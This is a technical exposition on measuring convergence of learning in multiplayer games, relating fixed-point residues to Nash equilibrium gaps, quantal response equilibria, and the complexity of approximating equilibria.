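In three-player matching pennies, every pure profile meets the equal-payoff condition because each player uses only one action. If any player mixes, all three must mix evenly to meet it. The rule therefore has nine fixed points, the even mixture and the eight pure profiles, and each pure profile has a gap of 1. At heads-heads-heads, multiplicative weights has zero residue, but Nash's map and the natural map both move player 3's probability of heads from 1 to 0.5.

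Learners that start with positive probabilities never reach a pure profile exactly, but they can get close to one. If all three players show heads with probability 0.99 and η is 0.1, no probability changes by more than about 0.001 in the next round, yet player 3 could gain 0.97 by switching to tails. Anyone who looked only at these changes for a few rounds would think that learning had finished.

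### Shrinking steps and running averages

Many learning rules reduce the step size over time, often in proportion to 1/t in round t. The change per round then tends to zero whether or not the strategies settle. In three-player matching pennies, a gradient step of size η moves the profile by at most about 1.22η, so with η = 1/t the change in round 1,000 is at most 0.0012. But the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so these small changes can still add up to any distance. In this game, gradient ascent from almost every starting profile spirals away from the only equilibrium and never settles, because there is no other fixed point.

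Running averages have the same property. After T rounds, one more round changes the average probability of any action by at most 1/(T + 1). Suppose a player shows heads in round 1, tails in rounds 2 and 3, heads in rounds 4 to 7, tails in rounds 8 to 15, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The share of heads is exactly one third at the end of each block of tails and close to two thirds at the end of each block of heads. The average keeps moving between these values, but after round 999 it never changes by more than 0.001 in one round.

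The bound also covers fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the others' past play. Fictitious play does not converge in a two-player version of a game from the experiments in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024), but the changes in its averages still shrink.

Dividing the change by the step size removes most of this effect. At (0.6, 0.7, 0.5), gradient ascent moves the profile by 0.0316 when η is 0.1 and by 0.000316 when η is 0.001, and dividing either change by η gives 0.316. For a running average, the equivalent is multiplying the change by T + 1, which gives the distance between the latest play and the average before it. In the example with doubling blocks, that distance does not shrink to zero.

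If the step is so large that the boundary cuts it short, the quotient is too small. With η = 10, for example, the profile moves by 0.906, so the quotient is only 0.09. Dividing by η also does not detect the false fixed points of multiplicative weights, because the profile does not move there and the quotient is still zero.

For one method, Cai and his co-authors prove how the quotient relates to the tangent residual. The extragradient method takes a trial step from the current profile, reads the payoffs there, and then takes the real step from the original profile using those payoffs. After the real step,

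tangent residual ≤ (1 + ηL + (ηL)²) · (length of the trial step) ÷ η,

where L limits how fast the payoff vectors change as the strategies change. In three-player matching pennies L is 1, because each player's payoff vector is a copy of another player's strategy, with the entries reversed in player 3's case. From (0.6, 0.7, 0.5) with η = 0.5, the trial step has length 0.158 and the factor in brackets is 1.75, so the bound is 0.553. The actual tangent residual after the step is 0.402.

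Another safeguard is to check for convergence over a longer window. Hussain and colleagues count a run as converged only if, over the last 2,500 rounds, the highest and lowest values of each probability differ by less than 0.00001 of the highest. This test detects slow cycles that a comparison of two successive rounds would miss. It still cannot show that the players have stopped at a Nash equilibrium, and the learning rule that Hussain and colleagues study usually stops somewhere else.

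### Resting at a quantal response equilibrium

That rule is a form of Q-learning. Each player keeps a score Qᵢ(a) for each action, moves it a fraction α of the way towards the action's latest payoff in every round, and chooses actions by the logit formula with the scores in place of the payoffs. The scores stop changing when they equal the payoffs, and the players are then at a fixed point of the logit map, which is a quantal response equilibrium.

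A prisoner's dilemma shows that the logit residue can be zero away from a Nash equilibrium. Two players each cooperate or defect. Both earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Defecting always earns exactly 1 more, whatever the other player does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. At a temperature of 0.5, the logit map therefore always gives defection a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.881. When both players defect with this probability, the logit residue is zero. But each player cooperates with probability 0.119 and loses 1 by cooperating, so the gap is about 0.12, or 0.04 as a share of the payoff range. The natural residual is 0.24 and the tangent residual is 1.

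The temperature τ limits how large the gap can be. A player at a quantal response equilibrium maximises expected payoff plus τ times the entropy of the strategy, which measures how evenly the strategy spreads its probability. No deviation can raise this total, so a deviation can raise the payoff only by as much as it lowers the entropy term. Entropy lies between 0 and ln m for m actions, so the gain from deviating is at most τ ln m. In the prisoner's dilemma this bound is 0.5 · ln 2 ≈ 0.35, almost three times the actual gap. The proof in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* also covers profiles that are only close to a quantal response equilibrium, by adding a term for the remaining residue.

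Hussain and colleagues replace the bound with an exact formula. At a quantal response equilibrium, player i's deviation gain is

gᵢ = τᵢ · (the largest ln xᵢ(a) − the average of ln xᵢ(a), weighted by xᵢ).

The formula follows from the fixed-point equation, which makes each action's payoff equal to τᵢ ln xᵢ(a) plus a constant. For the prisoner's dilemma, it gives 0.5 · (−0.127 + 0.365) ≈ 0.119, as expected. If a player mixes evenly, it gives zero, which is why the even mixture in three-player matching pennies is both a quantal response equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium at every temperature. With two actions, the bracket is at most about 0.278, so the gap at a temperature of 0.5 is at most 0.14. The maximum grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of actions.

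A lower temperature improves the guarantee but can prevent learning from converging. One of the conditions under which Hussain and colleagues prove convergence requires every player's temperature to exceed half the largest number of neighbours any player has, times a measure of how far the games between neighbours are from strict competition. In three-player matching pennies, this requires a temperature above 1, which is high. At a temperature of 1, a player who earns 1 from one action and 0 from the other chooses the better action only 73% of the time. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may also converge at lower temperatures.

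To remedy this, they start at a temperature that guarantees convergence and then reduce it only for the player with the largest deviation gain. They repeat this until the window test fails, and keep the last quantal response equilibrium they found. In a five-player game on a ring, both the gap from the formula and the total gap fell until the test failed after about 80,000 rounds. The scheme needs a coordinator who can compare the players' gains, so independent learners could not run it by themselves.

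Sometimes learning never settles and the residue of its update never reaches zero, but play still stays in a limited region. In *Beyond Strict Competition*, Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras study Q-learning in games that are close to zero-sum games on a network. They show that, in the long run, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of play from the zero-sum game's quantal response equilibrium is at most Nδ ÷ τ. Here N is the number of players, δ bounds how much any player's gain from a deviation differs between the game being played and the zero-sum game, and τ is the lowest temperature. The divergence measures the difference between probability distributions and is zero only when they are equal.

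With three players, δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.5, the limit is 0.06. For players with two actions, every probability is then within about 0.17 of its equilibrium value. The result limits the distance from a quantal response equilibrium, so it doesn't include the gap between that equilibrium and Nash.

### Updating the reference strategy

Entropy is what keeps the resting point away from the Nash equilibrium, since it pulls every player towards an even mixture. Lu, Zhu and Zhao (2025), in *Divergence-Regularized Discounted Aggregation*, replace the even mixture with a reference strategy r that changes over time. The players rest where

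xᵢ(a) = rᵢ(a) · exp(vᵢ(a) ÷ τ) ÷ S.

If r is the even mixture, this is the ordinary logit equation. Once learning settles, the resting point becomes the new reference, and learning starts again at the same temperature. In the prisoner's dilemma with τ = 0.5, each such cycle multiplies the odds of defecting by e² ≈ 7.4. The gap after successive cycles is 0.119, 0.018, 0.0025 and 0.0003, so it falls towards zero even though the temperature doesn't change.

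For a game in which each player moves once, Lu and colleagues bound the total gap at a resting point by τ · n · ln K, where n is the number of players and K is 1 divided by the smallest probability in the reference. The bound assumes a unique resting point. It is useful for the first cycle but gets looser as the reference approaches a pure strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the bound rises from 0.69 to 2.13 between the first and second cycles, while the actual total gap falls from 0.24 to 0.04.

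The convergence result therefore relies on another argument. If successive resting points converge, the penalty for moving away from the reference vanishes in the limit. The limit is then an exact Nash equilibrium, provided that learning without the penalty has a unique resting point. The paper does not prove when the resting points converge.

Three-player matching pennies shows that this condition matters. Lu and colleagues prove that each cycle settles if the temperature exceeds a number that depends on the game, which is ½ here. Near the equilibrium, we can calculate what each change of reference does. The part of the deviation that spirals is multiplied by

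1 ÷ √(1 − s + s²), with s = 1 ÷ (2τ).

At a temperature of 1 the factor is 1.15, so each new reference lies further from the equilibrium than the last, even though every cycle ends with a residue of zero. At a temperature of 0.4 the factor is 0.87, and the references converge. The factor is below 1 only at temperatures below ½, where the theorem does not guarantee that each cycle settles. Near the equilibrium, cycles still settle at temperatures as low as ¼, so the method works between ¼ and ½.

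In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the resting points converged. In a three-player game with three actions per player, the strategies settled within each cycle, and the total gap fell from cycle to cycle at a nearly exponential rate. An optimistic rule that had converged in two smaller games did not converge in this one. In three- and four-player versions of Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game, 20 cycles of the method gave a lower total gap than the other methods they tried. One of those, regularised Nash dynamics, also updates a reference strategy, but it was much slower and oscillated with four players.

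## What does a small residue say about the gap, and the reverse?

Whether a small residue guarantees a small gap depends on the map that defines the residue and on the shape of the players' payoffs. In finite games with mixed strategies, the guarantee holds for all the common maps. Conversely, a small gap guarantees a small residue for some maps, but not for the tangent residual.

### From the tangent residual to the gap

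Take one player i with strategy xᵢ and payoff vector vᵢ. Let tᵢ be the part of vᵢ that the boundary of the strategy set does not block, so that the length of tᵢ is this player's contribution to the tangent residual. Then

gᵢ ≤ √2 · ‖tᵢ‖.

The proof has four steps:

1. Let y be a best response. The expected payoff is linear in the player's own strategy, so the deviation gain is gᵢ = vᵢ · (y − xᵢ).
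2. Write vᵢ = tᵢ + bᵢ, where bᵢ is the blocked part. Projecting onto the tangent cone leaves a bᵢ that makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with every direction open to the player. The direction y − xᵢ is open, because the player can move straight towards y. So bᵢ · (y − xᵢ) ≤ 0, and therefore gᵢ ≤ tᵢ · (y − xᵢ).
3. The dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so gᵢ ≤ ‖tᵢ‖ · ‖y − xᵢ‖.
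4. Two probability distributions are never further apart than √2, the distance between two different pure strategies.

*Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* proves the same bound for the simpler gradient that subtracts the average everywhere. Cai and colleagues' paper on the extragradient method proves it for the tangent residual and any convex strategy set, with the set's diameter in place of √2.

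Let T be the tangent residual of the whole profile. The squares of the lengths ‖tᵢ‖ add up to T², so no player can gain more than √2 · T, and the total gap is at most √(2n) · T.

With two actions, the bound equals the difference d between the two payoffs, while the true gain is d times the probability of the worse action. In three-player matching pennies at (0.6, 0.7, 0.5), player 1's payoffs differ by 0.4 and player 1 plays the worse action 40% of the time, so the bound is 0.4 and the gain is 0.16. The bound equals the gain when a player always takes the worse action, so no constant smaller than √2 would work.

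Only step 1 depends on the shape of the payoffs. If a player's payoff is concave in their own strategy, it never rises above its tangent line, so the equality becomes gᵢ ≤ vᵢ · (y − xᵢ) and the rest of the proof still holds. Payoffs in finite games with mixed strategies are always concave in this sense.

The bound does not require the game to be monotone. A game is monotone if (v(y) − v(x)) · (y − x) ≤ 0 for every pair of profiles x and y, where v joins all the payoff vectors. Golowich and colleagues state a similar bound for unconstrained monotone games, but the proof above does not require comparing payoff vectors at two profiles. For example, the bound holds for three-player matching pennies, which is not monotone because moving from the even mixture to (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) makes the product +0.02.

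Monotonicity helps prove that learning makes the residue shrink. For monotone games whose gradients do not change too fast, Cai and colleagues show that the extragradient method reduces the tangent residual at a rate of 1/√T after T rounds, and the inequality then gives the same rate for the gap. They bound the tangent residual first because the gap, like the natural residual, can rise from one round to the next. In one of their runs, the square of the natural residual fell from 0.152 to 0.136 and then rose to 0.161.

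The same argument gives the extra term in the bound for profiles near a quantal response equilibrium. The entropy bonus keeps the payoff concave, so if s is the length of a player's projected gradient in the game with the bonus, the player can gain at most τ ln m + √2 · s by deviating in the original game, where τ is the temperature and m is the player's number of actions. For player 1 at τ = 0.5, the bound is 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55, while the true gain is 0.16.

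### The natural residual bounds the gain from both sides

Let p = Π[xᵢ + vᵢ] be the end of player i's natural step, and let rᵢ = ‖p − xᵢ‖ be its length. In a finite game,

rᵢ² ≤ gᵢ ≤ rᵢ · (√2 + ‖vᵢ‖).

Both directions follow from the projection inequality, (xᵢ + vᵢ − p) · (y − p) ≤ 0 for every strategy y.

For the left half, setting y = xᵢ and rearranging gives vᵢ · (p − xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ². The left side is what the player would gain by switching from xᵢ to p. No switch gains more than gᵢ, so rᵢ² ≤ gᵢ.

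For the right half, let y be a best response and split the gain at p:

gᵢ = vᵢ · (y − p) + vᵢ · (p − xᵢ).

The projection rule bounds the first term above by (p − xᵢ) · (y − p), which is at most rᵢ · √2. The second term is at most ‖vᵢ‖ · rᵢ. Adding the two gives the bound.

At (0.6, 0.7, 0.5), the numbers are:

| Player | rᵢ² | Deviation gain | √2 · ‖tᵢ‖ | rᵢ · (√2 + ‖vᵢ‖) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
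| 1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A short natural step limits the gain much more tightly than a small gain limits the step. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a natural step of length 0.01 limits the gain to about 0.028, while a gain of 0.01 limits the step only to 0.1.

The square cannot be removed. Suppose a player's two actions differ in payoff by 0.02 and the player takes the better one with probability 0.99. The gain is 0.01 · 0.02 = 0.0002. The natural step raises the probability to exactly 1, so its length is 0.01 · √2 ≈ 0.0141, and the square of that is 0.0002. Here the step is about 70 times the gain, although a small gain always means a small step.

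For projected gradient ascent with step size η, replacing vᵢ by ηvᵢ in the proof gives

rᵢ² ÷ η ≤ gᵢ ≤ rᵢ · (√2 ÷ η + ‖vᵢ‖),

where rᵢ is now the distance that the player moves in one round. Dividing the movement by η, as a safeguard against shrinking steps, is therefore more than a rule of thumb. Consider again the slow learner whose actions pay 0.50 and 0.51 and who starts with the worse one. With η = 0.1 it moves by 0.0007 per round. The bound turns this movement into a possible gain of 0.0105, and the true gain is 0.01.

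### A small gap with a large tangent residual

The tangent residual has no counterpart to the left half of that inequality. Suppose one action always has payoff 1 and the other always has payoff 0, and the player takes the better action with probability 1 − δ. The deviation gain is δ. The tangent residual is the length of the projected gradient, which is (½, −½) for every positive δ, so the residual is 0.71 until it drops to zero at δ = 0. At δ = 0.001, the gain is 0.001 and the natural residual is 0.0014, but the tangent residual is still 0.71.

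The mismatch can be worse when the player uses its rarest action less often. If every action has a probability of at least c, the player can move its strategy by c · tᵢ without leaving the strategy set, which gains c · ‖tᵢ‖². So ‖tᵢ‖² ≤ gᵢ ÷ c. This bound is useful in the middle of the strategy set but weakens without limit as c approaches zero.

This matters when choosing a measure for a particular learning rule. If multiplicative weights converges to a pure equilibrium like this one, the gap shrinks exponentially, but the tangent residual stays near 0.71 because play never reaches the boundary. Projected gradient ascent reaches the boundary after finitely many rounds, and the tangent residual then drops to zero.

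Taking one projected step before measuring removes the problem. A lemma of Cai and colleagues implies that after a gradient step of size η,

tangent residual at the new profile ≤ (1 ÷ η + L) · (length of the step),

where L again limits how fast the payoff vectors change. The square of a natural step is at most the total gap, so a profile with total gap G has a neighbour, one natural step away, whose tangent residual is at most (1 + L) · √G. In the example with the dominant action, the neighbour is the equilibrium itself once δ is at most ½. From (0.6, 0.7, 0.5) in matching pennies, the natural step leads to (0.8, 0.7, 0.4). The bound there is 0.63 and the tangent residual is 0.53. It is larger than the 0.32 at the old profile, because in this game gradient steps tend to lead away from the equilibrium.

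### Nash's map

Each map needs its own conversion from residue to gap, because what counts as an approximate fixed point can depend on the map, as Yannakakis (2008) notes in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*.

*On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Chen, Durfee and Orfanou, 2014) shows that if Nash's map changes no probability by more than ε, then no player can gain more than m² · ε^(1/3) by changing strategy, where m is the number of actions. The proof assumes that some action would gain a player more than this and derives a contradiction in two cases. If the player rarely uses that action, the map raises its probability by more than ε. If the player uses it often, some other action in use must earn less than the player's average, and the map cuts that other action's probability by more than ε.

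A residue of at most ε³ ÷ m⁶ therefore guarantees a gap of at most ε. With two actions and a target gap of 0.01, a residue of about 0.000000016 is enough. Chen and colleagues did not need a tight bound, because they wanted to show that finding approximate equilibria in anonymous games, where payoffs depend only on how many players choose each action, belongs to the complexity class PPAD. For this, the required residue can have a few times as many digits as the target gap.

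In practice the requirement is less severe, because a direct calculation shows that the gain is at most m · √ε. Let φ(a) again be the amount by which action a's payoff exceeds the player's current payoff, or zero if it doesn't, and let S be the sum of these amounts. Let k be the number of actions with φ = 0, and q the total probability the player gives them.

1. The formula for Nash's map can be rewritten as φ(a) = xᵢ(a) · S + (1 + S) · (change in xᵢ(a)). So φ(a) ≤ xᵢ(a) · S + (1 + S) · ε.
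2. Multiplying by φ(a) and adding over all actions shows that the sum of the φ(a)² is at most S · (the sum of xᵢ(a)φ(a)) + (1 + S) · S · ε.
3. The sum of xᵢ(a)φ(a) is at most q, because what the better actions earn above the average must balance what the others earn below it, and payoffs differ by at most 1. The map multiplies the probability of each of the k actions by 1 ÷ (1 + S). None of these cuts exceeds ε, so S · q ≤ (1 + S) · k · ε.
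4. Together, gᵢ² ≤ (1 + S) · (k + S) · ε. At least one action earns no more than the average, so k ≥ 1 and S ≤ m − k. Both factors are then at most m, and gᵢ² ≤ m² · ε.

With two actions, a residue of 0.000025 is enough to guarantee a gap of at most 0.01. The bound on the gap has to depend on the square root of the residue. Suppose one action has payoff 1, the other has payoff 0, and a player takes the second with probability δ. The player could gain δ by always taking the first action, but Nash's map changes each probability by only δ² ÷ (1 + δ). At δ = 0.01, the change is about 0.0001.

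The reverse direction, from a small gain to a small residue, is simpler. If the gain is at most ε, every φ(a) is at most ε and S is at most (m − 1) · ε, so Nash's map changes no probability by more than (m − 1) · ε. In the running example, it changes player 1's probabilities by 0.055 and player 3's by 0.045, less than their gains of 0.16 and 0.10. Approximate fixed points of Nash's map and ε-Nash equilibria are therefore equivalent up to polynomial factors. The natural residual differs from the gain in the opposite direction, since it can be much larger but not much smaller.

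### When payoffs are not concave in the player's own strategy

A neural-network policy is a strategy that a player controls through the network's parameters, and the payoff is rarely a concave function of those parameters. Step 1 of the first proof then fails, and a small gradient no longer limits the gain. Three small examples show what can go wrong:

- **A local optimum.** A player's payoff has one peak of height 0.3 and another of height 1. At the top of the lower peak the gradient is zero, and the player could still gain 0.7.
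- **A saddle.** A player has two parameters, and its payoff near zero is their product, as when one layer of a network multiplies the output of another. At (0, 0) both derivatives are zero. Changing either parameter alone does nothing, but raising both to 0.5 gains 0.25.
- **A plateau.** A player takes the better of two actions, worth 1 instead of 0, with probability p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ)). The derivative of the payoff in θ is p(1 − p). At θ = −10 it is 0.000045, while the player could gain almost 1.

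*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) defines a local Nash equilibrium as a profile where no player can gain by a small change to its own strategy. At a global equilibrium, no player can gain by a large change either. At every local equilibrium in the interior of the strategy space, each player's gradient with respect to its own strategy is zero, but a profile where these gradients are zero need not be a local equilibrium.

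Learning can even settle at a point that is not a local equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues construct a family of two-player games in which this happens. In one game of the family, each player chooses any real number, and the payoffs are

u₁ = −x₁² − 3x₁x₂ and u₂ = ½x₂² + x₁x₂.

At (0, 0) both gradients are zero. With x₁ fixed at 0, player 2's payoff is ½x₂², so 0 is player 2's worst choice. It would gain 0.5 by moving to 1 and 50 by moving to 10. Yet gradient learning with small steps spirals into (0, 0). If x₂ rises slightly above 0, player 1's best reply is −1.5x₂, and with x₁ that low, player 2 gains by moving x₂ back towards 0.

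The same paper constructs two-player zero-sum games with this defect and proves that potential games, in which one shared function reflects every player's incentives, do not have it. In potential games, all points that attract gradient learning are local equilibria. In other games, checking second derivatives can help detect the defect. In the example, the second derivative of u₂ in x₂ is +1, which shows that player 2 is at a minimum. The check cannot tell a lower peak from the highest one, so it does not establish a global equilibrium.

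### A condition that restores the guarantee

Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, replace concavity by a weaker requirement, the n-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It extends a condition from single-function optimisation to n players. There must be a constant μ > 0 such that, at every profile, the squared length of each player's gradient in its own strategy is at least 2μ times that player's deviation gain. Rearranged, this is an inequality between residue and gap:

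gᵢ ≤ (length of player i's own gradient)² ÷ (2μ).

Under this condition, every profile where all these gradients are zero is a global Nash equilibrium. The condition rules out local maxima that are not global, saddles in a player's own parameters, and plateaus, because at these points the gradient is small but the player could still gain substantially by deviating. It does not require payoffs to be concave.

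The reverse inequality requires only smoothness. If a player's gradient changes at a rate of at most L, a step of size 1/L along the gradient gains the player at least the gradient's squared length divided by 2L. So when the total gap is at most ε² ÷ (2L), no player's gradient is longer than ε. The paper gives this threshold as √(2Lε), but a player with loss ½Lx² has a gradient of length ε exactly when the possible gain is ε² ÷ (2L).

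One of the paper's examples shows what the condition leaves open. Two players both pay the cost

(x₁ − 1)²(x₂ + 1)² + (x₁ + 1)²(x₂ − 1)².

The game has three equilibria: (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the cost is 0, and (0, 0), where it is 2. At (0, 0) neither player can gain by moving alone, although each would gain 2 if they moved together to (1, 1). Near (0, 0) the bound equals the actual gain. At (0.1, 0), for example, player 1's gradient is 0.4 and μ is 4, so the bound is 0.4² ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.02, which is what player 1 would gain by returning to 0.

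The condition does not determine how fast the players learn either. If both players minimize (x₁ + x₂)² and a randomly chosen player takes each gradient step, they converge exponentially fast. Adding a very flat term in x₁ − x₂ to this shared objective slows convergence, although the condition still holds. Chao and Etesami prove exponential convergence of the total gap under an additional assumption about how the players' gradients interact, and propose a modified method that uses estimated best responses.

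The condition is strong. Chao and Etesami prove it for linear-quadratic games, where players jointly steer a linear system at quadratic cost, if the players' control rules stay bounded and the starting states vary in every direction. These games are not convex even with a single player, so the result goes beyond the classical theory, but it does not cover neural-network policies in general. The plateau example violates the condition. At θ = −10 the squared gradient is about 0.000000002 and the gain is almost 1, and lowering θ further makes the ratio of squared gradient to gain arbitrarily small. The theory also assumes unconstrained strategies, so it does not apply directly to probabilities.

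| Measure | What a small value implies | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent residual T | Every gain is at most √2 · T | Mixed strategies in a finite game; for other convex strategy sets, the diameter replaces √2 and payoffs must be concave in the player's own strategy |
| Natural residual r, step 1 | Every gain is at most r · (√2 + the length of the payoff vector) | Mixed strategies in a finite game |
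| Largest change ε under Nash's map | Every gain is at most m · √ε | Finite game with m actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1 |
| Projected gradient s with entropy bonus | Every gain is at most τ ln m + √2 · s | Finite game, temperature τ |
| Total gap G | The natural residual is at most √G; the tangent residual may still be large | Finite game |
| Gradient in a policy's parameters | Nothing about the gain by itself | General payoffs |
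| Gradient of length s in a player's own strategy | That player's gain is at most s² ÷ (2μ) | n-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, no boundaries |

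## Does a small gap mean that play is close to an exact equilibrium?

A small gap does not mean that play is close to an equilibrium. The slow learner with payoffs of 0.50 and 0.51 started as far from equilibrium as possible, yet it could gain only 0.01 by switching actions. If the payoffs differed by any other positive amount δ, the learner would start just as far away with a gap of δ, so no single positive threshold for the gap guarantees closeness in every game.

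Distance to equilibrium is the largest difference in any one probability between a profile and the nearest exact Nash equilibrium. Some experiments with language models report this distance instead of the gap.

The gap can also be tiny in games that aren't designed to have nearly equal payoffs. Suppose n players each choose A or B, and everyone earns 1 unless all of them choose B, in which case everyone earns 0. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when at least one player never chooses B. If every player chooses B with probability ½, each could gain only 1/2ⁿ by always choosing A, so the gap is about 0.000001 with 20 players. But to reach an equilibrium, at least one player would have to lower that probability from ½ to 0.

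Play that is close to an exact equilibrium does have a small gap. Suppose there are n players, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each player's strategy can be turned into their strategy in the same exact equilibrium by moving at most a fraction d of its probability. Then each action's payoff is within (n − 1)d of its equilibrium value, and each player's current payoff is within nd of theirs. Since no deviation is profitable at the equilibrium, no player can gain more than (2n − 1)d by deviating.

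### Weak and strong approximation

Etessami and Yannakakis use "weak approximation" for finding a weak fixed point, which is a point that a map barely moves, and "strong approximation" for finding a point near an actual fixed point. For Nash's map, weak approximation amounts to finding an ε-Nash equilibrium. Weak approximation depends on which map one chooses, while strong approximation depends only on where the fixed points are.

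In any one game, play with a small enough gap must be close to an equilibrium. Otherwise, there would be a sequence of profiles whose gaps shrink to zero while their distances from the set of equilibria stay above some fixed positive number. A subsequence would converge, and because the gap is continuous, its limit would have a gap of zero. The limit would then be an equilibrium, which is impossible if the profiles stay a fixed distance from every equilibrium. So if the gap tends to zero during learning, play approaches the set of equilibria. However, this argument doesn't establish how small the gap must be for play to be within a given distance of an equilibrium.

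For three or more players, the required gap can be absurdly small. Etessami and Yannakakis construct games in which an ε-Nash equilibrium lies at distance 1, or almost 1, from the only exact equilibrium, although ε is doubly exponentially small in the size of the game. The four-player construction works as follows:

1. When a payoff depends on the actions of two other players, its expected value contains the product of their probabilities. The payoffs can therefore force one player's equilibrium probability to equal the product of two others. Starting from ½ and squaring m times gives t = 1/2^(2^m).
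2. A further step compresses this into a three-player game with a single equilibrium. In it, player 1 takes action 1 with probability t/K and action 2 with probability 2t/K, where K is ten times the number of arithmetic steps.
3. A fourth player chooses between 1 and 2 and earns 1 if player 1 takes the action with that number. At equilibrium the fourth player always chooses 2, which pays t/K more.
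4. If the fourth player always chooses 1 instead, it could gain only t/K by switching. The other three still have nothing to gain, because their payoffs do not depend on the fourth player.

After 11 squarings, t is about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹⁷. Double-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so a program that computed the gap in the usual way would report an exact equilibrium. In the three-player version, the distance is slightly less than 1.

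With two players, each action's payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the game cannot square numbers in this way. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that for any target distance, there is an ε small enough that every ε-Nash equilibrium lies within that distance of an exact one, and that the number of digits in this ε is polynomial in the size of the game and of the target. They start from an ε-Nash equilibrium and call an action rare if its probability is at most √ε. Every other action must earn within √ε of the best one, since otherwise moving its probability to the best action would gain more than ε.

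A linear program then finds the smallest z for which some profile near the given one plays no rare action with probability above z and has no other action whose payoff is more than z below the best. The given profile achieves z = √ε. The smallest z is a fraction whose numerator and denominator have a limited number of digits, so it is either zero or above a known threshold. If √ε is below that threshold, the smallest z is zero, and the solution is an exact equilibrium near the given profile.

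Even this ε may have hundreds of zeros after the decimal point. The theorem rules out the doubly exponential case, but an ordinary gap of 0.001 still doesn't show how close play is to an exact equilibrium.

### PPAD and FIXP

Computer scientists use two classes of problems to describe how hard the two tasks are. PPAD contains problems whose solution is the end of a path. In a huge network where each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, a path that starts at a known point must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps. Finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is complete for PPAD, meaning that it is in the class and as hard as any problem in it. The same is true of finding an ε-Nash equilibrium with any number of players.

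FIXP contains the problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a continuous map built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, minimum and maximum. Yannakakis gives finding an exact equilibrium of a game with three or more players as its representative complete problem. Some of these games have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which a computer cannot print in full. *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) uses the name FIXPₐ for the class of approximate versions, which ask for a rational point within a given distance of an exact solution. If the maps may multiply only by constants, FIXP becomes PPAD, the class for which finding an exact two-player equilibrium is complete.

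Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for strong approximation, and finding one would settle the old square-root-sum problem, which asks whether the sum of the square roots of some given whole numbers is at most another given whole number. Etessami and Yannakakis show that this problem reduces to estimating a single probability in the unique equilibrium of a three-player game, even with an error allowance just below ½. *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility* (Elder, 2026) describes the problem as still open in November 2026 and explains why OpenAI's new algorithm for linear programming does not settle it. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (2026) improves the known upper limit on the problem's difficulty, but the new limit is far above polynomial time.

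Equilibria can be hard to compute even in games with a simple structure. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (Liu, 2026) studies anonymous games, where a player's payoff depends only on their own action and how many others choose each action. With n players and a fixed number of actions, known algorithms reach a gap of 1/nᵃ in polynomial time for any fixed a below 1. Liu proves that reaching a gap of 1/n with three actions takes more than polynomial time, assuming that PPAD's path-following problem takes exponential time. Reaching an exponentially small gap is PPAD-complete even with two actions. With three, finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete, and finding a profile near one is FIXPₐ-complete.

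*On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* proves FIXPₐ-completeness for auctions in which software bids for advertisers. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) lists as an open problem how hard it is to find a profile near a mixed equilibrium in potential games.

### Error bounds

An error bound is an inequality that limits the distance to equilibrium to a constant times the residue or the gap. If the constant is known, the residue or gap measured during learning gives a maximum distance to equilibrium.

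The constant relating the gap to the distance depends on the game. If one action is always better by δ and the player takes the other with probability q, the gap is qδ and the distance is q. The distance is therefore the gap divided by δ, so a gap of 0.001 means a distance of 0.1 if δ is 0.01 and 0.001 if δ is 1. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010) uses an example of this kind to study games in which every ε-Nash equilibrium lies within a distance Δ of an exact one. Under the stricter notion of a well-supported equilibrium, the player cannot use the worse action at all when ε is below δ, so only the exact equilibrium qualifies.

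In two-player zero-sum games, the distance to the nearest equilibrium is at most a constant times the total gap, because the total gap is the largest of finitely many linear functions. Other games may have no such constant. For example, in an n-player game where everyone earns 1 unless all choose B, the gap is the product of the players' probabilities of choosing B, and the distance is the smallest of these probabilities. The best bound on the distance is therefore the n-th root of the gap. With 20 players, the gap must fall to 10⁻²⁰ to guarantee a distance of at most 0.1.

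If the map is a contraction, the constant is explicit. A contraction brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor β < 1. Let x* be its fixed point and d the distance from x to x*. The distance from x to F(x) is the residue, and the distance from F(x) to x* is at most βd, so d ≤ residue + βd, and

d ≤ residue ÷ (1 − β).

Nash's map is not a contraction, but the logit map is a contraction when the temperature τ is high enough. In three-player matching pennies, its contraction factor β is 1/(2τ) if distance is the largest difference in any probability. At τ = 1 and the profile (0.6, 0.7, 0.5), the map changes player 2's probability the most, from 0.7 to 0.5, so the residue is 0.2. The distance to the map's fixed point, the even mixture, is therefore at most 0.2/(1 − β) = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the true distance is 0.2. At τ = 0.51, β is 0.98, and the same residue would give a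 useless bound of about 10.

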